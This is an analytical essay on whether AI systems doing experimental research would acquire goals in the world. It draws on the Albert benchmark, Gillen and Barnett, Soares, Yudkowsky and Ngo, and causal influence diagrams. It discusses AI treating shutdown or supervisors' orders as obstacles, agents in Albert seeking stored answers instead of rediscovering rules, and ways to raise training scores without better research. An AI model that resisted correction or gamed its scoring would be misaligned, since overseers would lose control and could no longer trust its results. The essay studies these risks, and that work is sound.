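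Protein folding had unusual advantages. Researchers had recorded protein structures in the same format for half a century, and the contest gave everyone a fair test. Most sciences don't have an archive like this. To build an AlphaFold for materials exposed to radiation in a fusion reactor, researchers would first have to run the experiments that produce the data.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a result came from the AI and how much from other people's measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude had that work to draw on, and we can learn little from the case about what Claude could have found without it.

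### How AI designs do in physical tests

AI that can predict a protein's shape can't necessarily predict what a new drug will do to a patient. In a 2024 paper, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for drugs discovered with AI. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, a much higher rate than the industry average. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. These numbers are small, and companies choose which drugs to put forward. Still, the pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but has not yet improved much on people's guesses about which biological process to target.

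One of the more encouraging drugs is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These groups are small, so a larger trial is needed to be confident that the drug works. In the same year, another company, Recursion, dropped a drug it had found with the help of AI, because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

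Testing a new material is quicker than running a clinical trial, but it is still necessary. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals with properties that the user specifies. When researchers made one of these crystals in a laboratory, its resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, compared with the 200 they had asked for, and two of its metals were arranged in a less orderly way than in the design. This is quite good for a first attempt, but if a rocket part needed the full 200, only the measurement would have revealed the problem.

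### When a simulation can stand in for an experiment

Calculation can replace some experiments. Space agencies, for example, calculate a probe's path to Jupiter instead of finding it by trial and error. They can do this because they know the equations of motion, astronomers have measured the masses and positions of the planets, and many earlier probes have followed their calculated paths. In general, we can trust a simulation when we know the equations, have measured the values that go into them, and have successfully checked the results in the same range of conditions.

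If one of the conditions fails, a simulation can still be useful, but it becomes more like a hypothesis. Suppose engineers simulate how heat passes through the steel wall of a tank. The flow of heat is proportional to the temperature difference and to the steel's conductivity, so if the value for conductivity is 10 per cent too high, the calculated flow will also be 10 per cent too high, however finely the computer divides up the wall. And if engineers have checked the simulation only at room temperature, its results may be badly wrong when the steel is close to melting.

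Philosophers disagree about whether experiments have any advantage beyond this. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued that a model can surprise its users, while an experiment can also *confound* them. A surprise follows from their own assumptions in a way they hadn't foreseen, while a confounding result doesn't fit those assumptions. For example, no simulation of Newton's theory would have produced Mercury's actual orbit. Emily Parke, a philosopher of biology, has argued against ranking experiments above simulations in general. A trial on mice may be a worse guide to human patients than a good calculation is to the path of a space probe, even though mice are made of the same stuff as people. Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who writes about simulation, sees the important difference in what justifies applying the results to the thing people want to know about. With a simulation,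 the justification is what they already know about how to model such things.

Morgan's and Winsberg's views fit together on this last point. A simulation can be at least as trustworthy as an experiment when people's background knowledge is good, but when it is poor, they need something that can confound them. An AI might have better background knowledge than any person, but running its own model could not show it that the model leaves something out.

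### The fusion rocket

Barnett doubted that simulations were good enough for the fusion rocket. Fusion is a demanding test of simulation because small errors can have large effects. In the most common design, two heavy forms of hydrogen fuse into helium in a *plasma*, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from the atoms. About a fifth of the energy goes to the helium, which stays in the plasma and heats it, while neutrons carry the rest away. The gain *Q* is the fusion power divided by the heating power that people have to supply from outside. If *f* is the share of the plasma's heat losses that the helium makes up for, then in a steady plasma

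*Q* = 5*f* / (1 − *f*).

With *f* = 2/3, *Q* is 10. Suppose a simulation gets the temperature, density and fusion power right, but the real heat losses are 20 per cent higher than predicted. Then *f* falls to about 0.56 and *Q* to 6.25. If the losses are 20 per cent lower, *Q* rises to 25. An error of this size can decide whether a fusion engine is worth building, though it would hardly matter in a simulation of a water tank.

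Heat escapes from a fusion plasma mostly through turbulence. The turbulence is chaotic, but designers mainly need its average effect. Today's codes can often predict this fairly well in the hot core of a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped device that holds plasma in a magnetic field. The simulations are feasible because they average over the rapid circling of particles around the field lines. But conditions in the core also depend on the temperature near the edge, which is harder to predict, and designers have to allow for sudden collapses of the whole plasma. Designers also need to know how walls and magnets stand up to neutrons over long periods. Tests in ordinary nuclear reactors can only partly show this, because most of the neutrons there have much less energy than those from fusion.

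Another way to produce fusion is to compress a pellet of fuel with lasers, as physicists do at the National Ignition Facility in California. Their simulations led them to expect that by 2012 they would reach ignition, where the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to keep themselves going. They fell well short and spent another ten years changing the targets and the laser pulses. In December 2022 they got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Their simulations had become a good guide by then, but only when combined with the results of earlier shots. Before the successful shot, researchers at the laboratory used a model that combined the two to put its chance of ignition at over 70 per cent.

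Barnett's claim therefore still holds in 2026, at least for a whole rocket. Nobody has flown a fusion engine, so nobody has validated a simulation of one under the relevant conditions. Engineers could still test a magnet, a fuel pellet or a piece of wall on its own, and use simulations to decide which tests to run and how to combine the results, instead of launching one rocket after another until something worked. An AI that was very good at this might need far fewer tests than a human team, but it would still need some.

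### Discovering the laws of an unfamiliar world

Reasoning well about new experimental results is a different skill from knowing old ones, and ordinary science exams don't separate the two. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that counting correct answers can't distinguish reasoning from recalling familiar problems. One solution is to change the laws of nature in a simulation. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds for AI agents to investigate, including some with an altered law of gravity and some with hidden particles resembling dark matter.

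The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, ran a broader test across several sciences. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a system called Albert, which divides research among several copies of a language model. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. They repeat this until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Another copy, the Chronicler, summarises the records when they get too long.

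Albert worked in five virtual worlds, each with three to six simulated instruments and about five hidden rules. Rowstron and Chadha made the rules very unlike Earth's, so that ordinary scientific intuition could be misleading. They kept the details secret to keep them out of later models' training data. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only its best counted. Other AI models judged how many rules each model had found, and people checked many of these judgements.

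| Virtual world | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

The overall score runs from 0 to 1. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 could have scored at most 0.72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 0.64. Newer models generally did better, and ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports a significant improvement over the previous six months. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the best systems by that autumn may well have been stronger.

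The scoring was generous in some ways. A model that finds all the rules in half of its attempts has an 87.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Albert also lost no points for adding false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two invented ones scored the same as the three true ones alone. But it got no credit for rules that were partly right. In early runs some agents looked for the records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules, and Rowstron and Chadha had to block access to those records. They also worry that worlds created with the help of AI models may happen to suit such models.

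In a second test, closer to engineering, Albert had to choose the amounts of 40 ingredients in an imaginary alloy using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. Rowstron and Chadha ran each arrangement 50 times. They expected that letting Albert write its own programs or keep notes on strategy between runs would help, but found surprisingly little automatic benefit. With programming allowed, Gemini 3.1 made the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments a run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. Some models wrote such large programs to search for good mixtures that they ran out of time or memory. Albert therefore had to judge when to stop calculating and take another measurement, and when to stop measuring.

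These results are evidence that at least some language models can do more than repeat or slightly rearrange what they have read. They can form hypotheses about unfamiliar rules, test them and find the right answer. But Albert did this by experimenting, and it could not have worked out the rules of its worlds from what it had read about Earth. Although the researchers had simulated those worlds, they were the thing Albert was studying.

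Albert also had an easier time than a laboratory scientist would. Its instruments worked, every world was fully observable, and it could repeat an experiment without waiting for cells to grow or ordering more steel. Rowstron and Chadha stress that they tested scientific search under controlled conditions, not discovery in the real world. To do as well in a laboratory, an AI would also have to deal with contaminated samples and broken equipment, and the rules it was looking for might be ones that nobody had thought to write into a program.

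## The argument that experimental research requires pursuing real-world outcomes

Albert's instruments always worked and its samples never ran out, but things go wrong in a real laboratory. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI could keep going when they do only if it chose its actions for their results in the world. If so, an AI that could carry out large experimental projects would have goals in the behavioural sense, whether or not its developers meant to give it any.

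### From unknown steps to chosen outcomes

The argument starts with how people specify research projects. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, Gillen and Barnett consider an AI that could speed up projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project about thirtyfold, which means doing about 97 per cent of the work. Nobody can list the steps of such a project beforehand, so people have to specify it by the outcome they want. This is hard to dispute for a whole project, but people can often specify a single experiment by its steps. For example, someone who wants the melting point of a new alloy can give a technician a complete written procedure for measuring it. A project can therefore be outcome-oriented even though many of its parts are not.

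Gillen and Barnett add that the obstacles in novel science are new and varied. A researcher may lack a skill and have to learn it or find a way to do without it. Money may be short one month and machine time the next. Choosing an experiment may require sorting through a messy debate about which earlier data are real. They also give examples from outside the laboratory. A programming assistant may have to track down a strange hardware fault, and a mathematical AI may produce results so complicated that it has to invent a new notation before people can follow them. Novel science would have many obstacles even without experiments, which add more because materials and machines fail in ways nobody has described.

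The next premise connects obstacles with goals. Gillen and Barnett think a system can handle obstacles more efficiently if it keeps some representation of the outcome, waits to see what goes wrong, and then searches for an action that still leads there. Good responses to very different obstacles may have nothing in common except that they lead to the same outcome. In principle, a system could instead store a response to every obstacle in advance, but there are too many possible obstacles, and most of the computation would go on problems that never come up. Stored responses also wouldn't help with a kind of obstacle that nobody had thought of. Gillen and Barnett also argue by induction that a system that has got past a hundred obstacles on the way to some outcome can probably get past another of roughly the same kind.

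The argument's last premise is that the system has to learn new facts and skills as it works, and decide for itself what to learn. It may need to look up a physical constant, read the manual for a machine, or invent a method. The laboratory example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who discovered how nerve cells produce the electrical pulses that they use as signals. Most nerve fibres are too thin for an electrode, so planning the experiment required knowing that biologists had found extremely large fibres in some squid. Hodgkin and Huxley put electrodes inside one of these fibres and measured the voltage across its membrane, and they eventually explained the pulse by the movement of charged atoms through the membrane.

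The example shows that discoveries build on one another, but not that one agent has to direct all the learning. The zoologist John Young had drawn attention to the squid's giant fibres in the 1930s, and Hodgkin and Huxley then used them for a purpose of their own. Gillen and Barnett argue for self-directed learning mainly because it is faster. A person who decided what the AI should learn next would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and the AI would spend much of its time waiting. If the AI tells the person what to teach it and the person agrees, the AI is in effect directing its own learning, although the person might still refuse to teach it something obviously harmful. So the claim that an AI scientist must direct its own learning applies to fast research, since slower research has managed with many people each learning part of what was needed.

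### Whether an experiment is a pure outcome

By Gillen and Barnett's formal condition, a goal concerns an outcome if the actions *A* reveal nothing more about success to someone who already knows the later state *S*. Gillen and Barnett explain that *S* needs to include only the facts relevant to the goal, not the state of the whole world. A constraint works the other way round. If *C* stands for keeping a constraint, *S*₀ for the situation while the system acts, and I for mutual information, then

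I(*C*; *S* | *A*, *S*₀) = 0,

because someone who knows what the system did, and in what situation, learns nothing more about *C* from how things turned out.

A rocket in orbit fits the condition for an outcome well, but an experimental result fits it less well because its value depends on how the experimenter got it. Suppose a researcher writes in a laboratory notebook that a drug works, with a *p*-value of 0.04. If the researcher planned and ran one analysis, this is modest evidence for the drug. But if the researcher ran 20 independent analyses on a useless drug and wrote down the best one, the chance of getting at least one *p*-value below 0.05 was about 64 per cent. The notebook looks the same in both cases, so an observer who has read it still learns something from hearing what the researcher did.

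Gillen and Barnett could answer that *S* should include whether the drug works. But the researcher can't look that up, which is why they ran an experiment, and they have to trust the procedure. A system that does experiments well therefore needs constraints on how it gets its results as well as an outcome to aim for. A system that aimed only at a significant result in the notebook would be a bad scientist, however good it was at getting past obstacles.

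This is compatible with what Gillen and Barnett say, since they allow for constraints and deny that a powerful AI must pursue its outcome "by any means necessary". But they worry that simple constraints will fail when a clever system is looking for ways to reach an outcome. A system banned from making false statements, for example, could still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. In the laboratory, a system required to report every analysis could still choose which patients to study. Gillen and Barnett think a more robust constraint, such as not manipulating someone, is most naturally defined by its results, such as whether the person's beliefs became less true.

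### A project with 200 steps

Long projects need a way to recover from obstacles. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of hitting an unforeseen obstacle. A fixed script that stops at the first obstacle will finish with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. A system that recovers from 95 per cent of obstacles has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step, so it will finish with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

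| Share of obstacles overcome | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2% |
| 50% | 82% | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 96% |

A script is often good enough for a short experiment but nearly useless for a long project. Restarting after each failure can help if the obstacles come up at random. The script will then finish about once in 57 attempts, which may be acceptable for a computer simulation that takes a minute. But if an obstacle is there every time, such as a weakness in the alloy, the script will never finish.

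Gillen and Barnett are therefore right that something has to recover from obstacles if a long project is to succeed, but it doesn't have to be the AI. This project meets four obstacles on average. If a script calls an engineer each time, and the engineer can deal with 95 per cent of them, the project again has an 82 per cent chance of success, although the script has no more of a goal than a welding arm does. The drawback is that each obstacle takes up some of the engineer's time.

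The calculation also doesn't imply that the system will still be pursuing a goal after step 200, because the 82 per cent figure would be the same whether the system then stopped or kept pursuing one. A system can search hard for a way around a blocked pipe because its current task requires it, and do nothing once the task is over.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the system would treat human correction as an obstacle. Suppose each step also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that a supervisor calls off the project. A system that overcomes 95 per cent of the technical obstacles will finish about 67 per cent of the time if it always obeys the supervisor, and 82 per cent of the time if it ignores the supervisor. Skill at overcoming technical obstacles doesn't make a system disobedient, but anyone who counts only finished projects will prefer the disobedient system, so a lot depends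 on how developers score the work during training.

Gillen and Barnett's inductive argument applies to obstacles "in roughly the same reference class", and it isn't obvious that an order to stop belongs in the same class as a blocked pipe. A good laboratory technician solves many kinds of problems without treating the head of the laboratory's instructions as problems to get around. But many ordinary obstacles in research do come from people, such as a supplier who refuses to deliver early or a colleague who has booked the microscope. An AI that ran a project would need to know when to look for a way around someone's refusal and when to accept it. People learn this distinction, and an AI might too, but being good at research would not automatically give it that knowledge.

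### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky had already argued about this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in written conversations in late 2021. Ngo thought it plausible that AI systems could become much better than people at understanding the world while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Human beings evolved by surviving and competing with one another, but developers could train an AI mostly on questions and answers. Ngo saw GPT-3, then a leading language model, as some evidence for his view because it could do some reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent.

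Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science would be more dangerous for an AI to do than proving theorems, similar to those Barnett later gave to simon. People have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and in many kinds of science it also has to devise experiments. He considered devising experiments a form of planning, because the AI has to search for an arrangement whose consequences depend on which hypothesis is true.

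This is a fair description of designing experiments, but such planning can be very limited. A program that ranks tests on a failed rocket engine by expected information gain is choosing among arrangements by their predicted consequences. It won't do anything if somebody unplugs the pressure gauge. It does the planning that Yudkowsky described, with hardly any of the persistence that makes a goal worrying. A system needs that persistence when it also has to get the experiment done.

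Yudkowsky saw this as a matter of degree. He agreed that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run might be less dangerous than one doing active science, though more dangerous than one doing mathematics. But he didn't see how such an AI could do anything important enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. Someone who only wants to know whether a useful AI scientist would be safe doesn't have to require that it protect the world in this way.

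They also discussed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems, much like the one Gillen later attributed to simon. Yudkowsky thought it could be somewhat safer, but that someone could turn it into a real-world planner by describing the actual situation to it and carrying out its answer. He thought the danger came from the structure of planning, not from anything like caring about reality. He compared the planner to an AI that drives only red cars, which would probably need very little change to drive blue ones. The comparison is a good warning about misuse and accidents, but it doesn't show that the planner would make the change itself, and simon claimed only that it wouldn't.

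Ngo suggested, as another limit, that developers might train an AI to run experiments over a few hours or days, so that it became very good at them but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky counted limits on memory among the obvious precautions but didn't expect them to be enough. He recalled one language model that, after training on passages of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), could handle passages about ten times as long. The systems of 2021 did have the limit Ngo described, but it was never likely to last. People want to hand over longer tasks, so developers have since put a great deal of effort into making AI systems work for longer without losing track.

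In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered two accounts of how scientists make discoveries. In the first, a scientist has to be very goal-directed in choosing and testing hypotheses. In the second, discoveries depend on flashes of insight from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's real-world consequences. The second account would support the hope for an AI that has insights but no goals.

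Yudkowsky answered that the first account was true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in particular places, and that their sense of where to look comes from past successes and failures. People don't plan each step when they walk across a room, but they learned to walk by falling over as babies. He compared insight and effort to the hands of a watch, which seem to move independently even though the same mechanism drives both.

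Ngo thought this was probably right about human scientists, but perhaps only because evolution had done so little to prepare them for science. Evolution has prepared people much better for sport, where a coach can tell a player what to practise and the player then relies almost entirely on trained intuition. Sport seems to be the better comparison for an AI. Yudkowsky's example of the walker shows that a skill can come from goal-directed learning, but a walker's reflexes don't now pursue anything by themselves. Developers could likewise train a model on the successes and failures of past research until it was good at judging where to look, while somebody else decided what it should look for. Whether that training would also give the model aims of its own is a separate question.

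Yudkowsky also expected important science to need deep thought, such as giving up an old generalisation, finding a new way to represent a question, or working out which questions to ask. Inventing advanced nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) would require such thought in areas where real tests are expensive and simulations cost even more, so developers couldn't train an AI on a billion examples. He asked why anything that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans or the AI itself. He didn't rule out a skilful scientist that had ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he said it would surprise him.

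Language models can now do far more than GPT-3 could, and Albert discovered some rules that could not have been in its models' training data. Perhaps parts of scientific discovery need less depth than Yudkowsky thought, or perhaps the newer models think more deeply. Nobody can measure the depth of a system's thinking except by what it achieves, so this evidence fits both explanations. Yudkowsky also said that if a model built from shallow patterns started producing good science, he would wonder whether the patterns had added up to something deep. That may be reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test by looking at what AI can do. A more informative test would be whether systems that are better at science also pursue things that nobody asked for.

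### Wanting things in the behaviourist sense

By 2023 some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered them in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense", as he put it, is the same as having it as a goal in the behavioural sense. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he said that people wouldn't normally describe a blender as wanting to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

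Soares argued that AI systems were bad at long tasks for more or less the same reason that they showed little sign of wanting things. Long plans keep running into obstacles, so an AI that succeeds at them will probably be one that overcomes each obstacle and returns to its target. He added, admitting that he gave even less argument for this, that the target need not be the one the AI was trained on. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting good food and friends who admired them, and later invented birth control. If a system had the wrong target, someone trying to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

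The title claims only a correlation, which is plausible. The post goes further and describes it as a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for a system to succeed at long tasks without more wanting. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, objected to this stronger claim. Suppose someone asks a model which action would produce the most of *X*, and the model gives a good answer. The model may not want *X*, because it might give an equally good answer about *Y* if asked. Both answers would take account of obstacles, but the user chooses the target and can change it with a different request. Christiano pointed out that the usual arguments about danger rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. In his view, it was a sleight of hand to define wanting so broadly that any system which completes a long task has it, and then to conclude that the system will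 resist its supervisors.

One defender of the post replied that a system which wants whatever people tell it to want still wants something. He considered it a separate question whether people could see and control what it wanted, and agreed that the outlook would be much better if they could. In this broad sense of wanting, Soares's claim is close to a tautology, as Soares himself said. The conclusion that a system would resist shutdown also requires its target to stay the same when people try to change it.

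Christiano's example raises the question of how much a model has to do if someone asks it only for the next step. In an earlier comment on a similar idea, Soares had argued that nobody could ask an AI once for a complete research plan and then switch it off, because the right next experiment depends on the results so far. Even if each experiment had only two possible results, a full plan for 20 successive experiments would have more than a million branches. Most branches would require working out what a surprising result meant before anyone knew whether it would occur. The AI therefore has to be there when the results come in. Another commenter replied that someone could just ask the model again after each result.

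Albert worked in roughly this way, with a program that kept passing the work between copies of a language model. The whole system kept working towards a theory of its world after hypotheses failed, so it had a goal in the behavioural sense. But we can't infer from this that any of the copies would have pursued that goal, or any other, outside the loop. As one participant in the discussion of Soares's post pointed out, a calculator is still a tool when someone builds it into a machine that pursues a goal.

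Where the goal comes from determines what people can do about it. They can read, change or delete a goal written into the surrounding program's instructions, but changing those instructions may not help if the model itself has acquired a goal. However, the same participant described how developers might keep giving such a loop more freedom to deal with obstacles, since it works better each time, until the whole system was dangerous even though no model in it had goals of its own. He thought there were strong reasons why this might not happen, but a laboratory that kept expanding what its software could do without asking permission would be taking the first steps towards it.

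Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, asked Soares for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered his own. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems could write novels that readers in a blind comparison would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If they could, he was 85 per cent confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which puts the chance of both at roughly 60 per cent. He expected most real-world agency to come from programs that prompt a model to plan, criticise and summarise, rather than from the model itself.

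Turner's date has passed, but the part of his prediction that conflicts with Soares's view is hard to check. Turner said he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and another commenter thought this was almost the whole disagreement. Writing a novel is also a weak test of Soares's argument. A novel is long, but once an author has decided how the story ends, little happens in the world to stop them from planting clues in the early chapters. Christiano made a similar point about foreshadowing. A year in a laboratory contains many more of the surprises that Soares thinks make wanting necessary, so if an AI wrote good novels without wanting anything, that would not show it could also run a laboratory that way.

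Another commenter accepted that Soares's argument applied to planning but doubted that it applied to design. An AI might design a rocket in one attempt from a written specification. Engineers would then build a prototype, find out what the specification had left out, and give the AI a better specification. The engineers would deal with the obstacles, leaving the AI only to answer questions. The commenter saw some risk of getting designs that merely looked right, but no strong pressure towards them. Yudkowsky had argued instead that inventing something difficult means trying an idea, seeing how it fails and trying another, which is already a way of getting past obstacles. The commenter thought a large enough network might do by something like intuition what people do by reflection.

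AI systems have turned out to work more as Yudkowsky expected. The leading models now reason at length before they answer, and often test and revise a draft several times. But the obstacles they overcome this way are mostly flaws in the draft. A system that keeps removing flaws until a design meets the specification has a goal, but that goal can still be limited to designs. The system might work very persistently to fix a crack in a simulated fuel tank and do nothing about a cancelled budget. The design commenter was therefore probably wrong to expect good designs without iteration, but may have been right that designing is safer than managing a project.

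Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, later reviewed Soares's post. He agreed with its main observation, which he thought was obvious but important: investors complain that AI can't yet run a company by itself, and this same limitation reassures people who worry about AI. Companies are trying to overcome this limitation, and the more they succeed, the less reassurance it will offer. But Byrnes didn't think the post showed that disaster was unavoidable, and he described three ways it might be avoided.

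An AI could want to complete a long project and also want to act with integrity and be helpful, as people can. If it wants the latter strongly enough, it will put integrity and helpfulness first when they conflict with finishing the project. This would suit experimental science, where doing the job well includes following an honest procedure. But two of Gillen and Barnett's concerns apply here. A clever system might get around its constraints, and training might not be able to produce exactly the wants that developers intend.

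Byrnes next suggested that developers could design the AI's desires so that turning against people never seems like a good idea to it, even in situations unlike its training. He connected this with supervising how an AI works as well as what it achieves. He thought the idea was sound in principle but was sceptical about doing it in practice.

The remaining way to avoid this problem is to keep people involved instead of building AI systems that complete long projects by themselves. In experimental science, people would carry out the experiments or at least decide which ones to do. This arrangement is close to Simon's theoretical assistant, and Byrnes acknowledged that economic pressure would work against it.

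### Bounded and open-ended goals

The replies to Soares mostly concern who sets an AI's target, but it also matters how demanding the target is. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the melting point of a new alloy to within half a degree. Single readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The laboratory needs 62 readings to be 95 per cent sure that their average is close enough, 174 to be 99.9 per cent sure, and 383 to be 99.9999 per cent sure.

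An AI that has to reach 95 per cent certainty about this sample by the end of the week has a *bounded goal*, because at some point it will have succeeded or run out of time, and nothing it does afterwards can affect whether it met the goal. If the AI instead has to make the answer as certain as possible, it has an *open-ended goal*. Another reading will always help a little, and a better furnace, a bigger budget or another year might help more. The two systems could behave identically for the first 62 readings and overcome the same equipment faults.

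A bounded goal gives a system much less reason to pursue instrumental goals, but it can still leave some. A system that has to finish by Friday could still have a reason to avoid being switched off on Wednesday, though it would have no reason to gain influence that would only be useful the following year. The bound also has to cover how thoroughly the system checks its work. If the system has to be as sure as possible that it has reached 95 per cent, it can keep checking the furnace for ever, so its goal is still open-ended.

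Gillen and Barnett doubt that a time limit would keep a capable research system safe. They imagine an assistant that does four hours' worth of human work at a time and makes research thirty times faster. A researcher working 12 hours a day would have to give it 90 tasks a day, or one every 8 minutes. If the assistant forgot everything between tasks, it would spend each one catching up, like a newcomer to the Manhattan Project. If it remembered, it could build up skills and make plans that lasted longer than four hours, so it would no longer be a four-hour assistant.

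They are right that a useful assistant needs some memory, but remembering facts is different from keeping a goal. A laboratory notebook can hold results from one week to the next without holding a goal, and a new assistant could read it each morning, though this would take some time. The risk is that the assistant would also use its notes to carry a plan forward. A researcher could check the notes for this, but not very carefully in the 8 minutes that a thirtyfold speed-up leaves for each task. If the assistant made research only three times faster, the researcher would have 80 minutes.

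An AI could also take its goal from each new task. Gillen and Barnett describe one that reads a puzzle's description and then pursues whatever goal it specifies. They point out that in a longer task, the AI might mistake other text for a puzzle description and change its goal. This concern is realistic, since attackers already hide instructions for AI systems in web pages and documents. Changing goals too easily would make an AI unreliable, but Soares feared a different failure, and his argument depends on the AI's goal being too hard to change.

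How far an experimental result implies goals about the world depends on the task.

| What people ask for | When the work is over | What the AI has to get past by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The melting point of this sample by Friday | After enough readings, or on Friday | Drifting sensors, cracked crucibles |
| An alloy that lasts a year in a fusion reactor | When an alloy passes the test | Failed alloys, missing skills, late deliveries |
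| A working fusion rocket | When the rocket flies | All of these, as well as budgets, staff and regulators |
| As much knowledge about alloys as possible | Never | Anything that interferes with learning more |

An AI that reliably does any of these by itself has a goal in the behavioural sense. But the goal of measuring a melting point may involve only a furnace and a sample, which makes it more like a chess program's goal than Gillen and Barnett's conclusion suggests. They assume that a system's goals will be at least as ambitious as the science it was built to do, but even if they are right, measuring a melting point is not very ambitious.

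The rocket example supports the argument better. Whoever runs the project has to keep money, people and permissions in place for years, so an AI that did this by itself would need to be good at dealing with anyone who might stop the project. Its goal would still end when the rocket flew, and could still include obeying an order to cancel. But ignoring people's objections would often help the project, and an order to cancel would look much like any other objection. A laboratory could avoid some of this by dividing the project into tasks like measuring a melting point and having people decide what to do after each one, so that people, not the AI, would be pursuing the rocket.

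## How research is scored in training and what a system learns to aim at

An AI that does only small tasks for a laboratory still has to learn to do them well, and developers teach it by scoring its work. Barnett and simon agreed that rewarding an AI for its effects on the world is a reason for concern. They disagreed about whether developers could reward good research any other way, and about what the AI would learn to aim at if they did.

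### From the output to the score

Formal proofs are the easiest kind of research to score, because a program called a proof checker can test whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on what people later do with the theorem.

A laboratory measurement can come before or after the AI's output. If an AI predicts the melting point of an alloy that somebody measured last year, developers only have to compare two numbers. The contest that AlphaFold entered worked like this, because laboratories had already found the structures. If the AI proposes a new alloy instead, someone has to make a sample, heat it and take readings before developers can score it. The AI could then earn a high score either with a good alloy or with instructions that happen to make the furnace read high. Even a prediction can affect a later reading if the technician knows what number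 to expect, so a careful laboratory would hide the prediction.

A human reader can only judge an output after it is produced. The score depends on what the reader believes after reading, so anything that changes that belief can change the score. Later usefulness takes the longest to score. For a report on a new engine to prove useful, somebody has to believe it and find money and staff, and the staff have to build an engine that works.

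| Training signal | Path from output to score | Ways to raise the score without better research |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Proof, fixed program, verdict | Exploiting an error in the program |
| Measurement that already exists | Prediction, comparison with the stored result | Finding the stored result |
| New measurement | Design, sample, instrument reading | Disturbing the sample or the instrument |
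| Reader's judgement | Report, reader's opinion, grade | Sounding more convincing than the evidence allows |
| Later usefulness | Report, decision to build, device, use | Anything that gets the device built and used |

Only the last three paths run through events that the output can ordinarily change. When a program can check the answer, developers usually use that check to score the output. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes this as the typical starting point for models that reason at length. Machine-learning papers call such a score an *outcome reward*, but the outcome is often only the final answer to a problem, which need not be an event in the world.

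### When influencing something raises the score

Researchers can draw these paths as a *causal influence diagram*. It has one node for the system's decision, at least one for its score, and others for whatever else matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple condition for diagrams with a single decision. A system can gain by using its decision to influence something, *X*, only if a path of arrows runs

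decision → … → *X* → … → score.

If no such path exists, influencing *X* is useless to the system. If one does exist, the actual numbers determine whether the system gains.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends posts and earns a point whenever the user clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the AI may gain by showing posts that stir people up and make their clicks easier to predict. They suggest scoring the AI instead by the clicks that a separate model predicts. The posts may still change people's opinions, but the AI no longer earns points for that. The separate model has to predict what users would have clicked on with their original opinions, or the AI will again have an incentive to change them.

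The condition therefore separates effects that raise the score from side effects. This is close to a distinction simon drew. He accepted that a design for a fusion reactor would tend to lead to one, but thought training would not select designs for that effect unless it counted towards the score.

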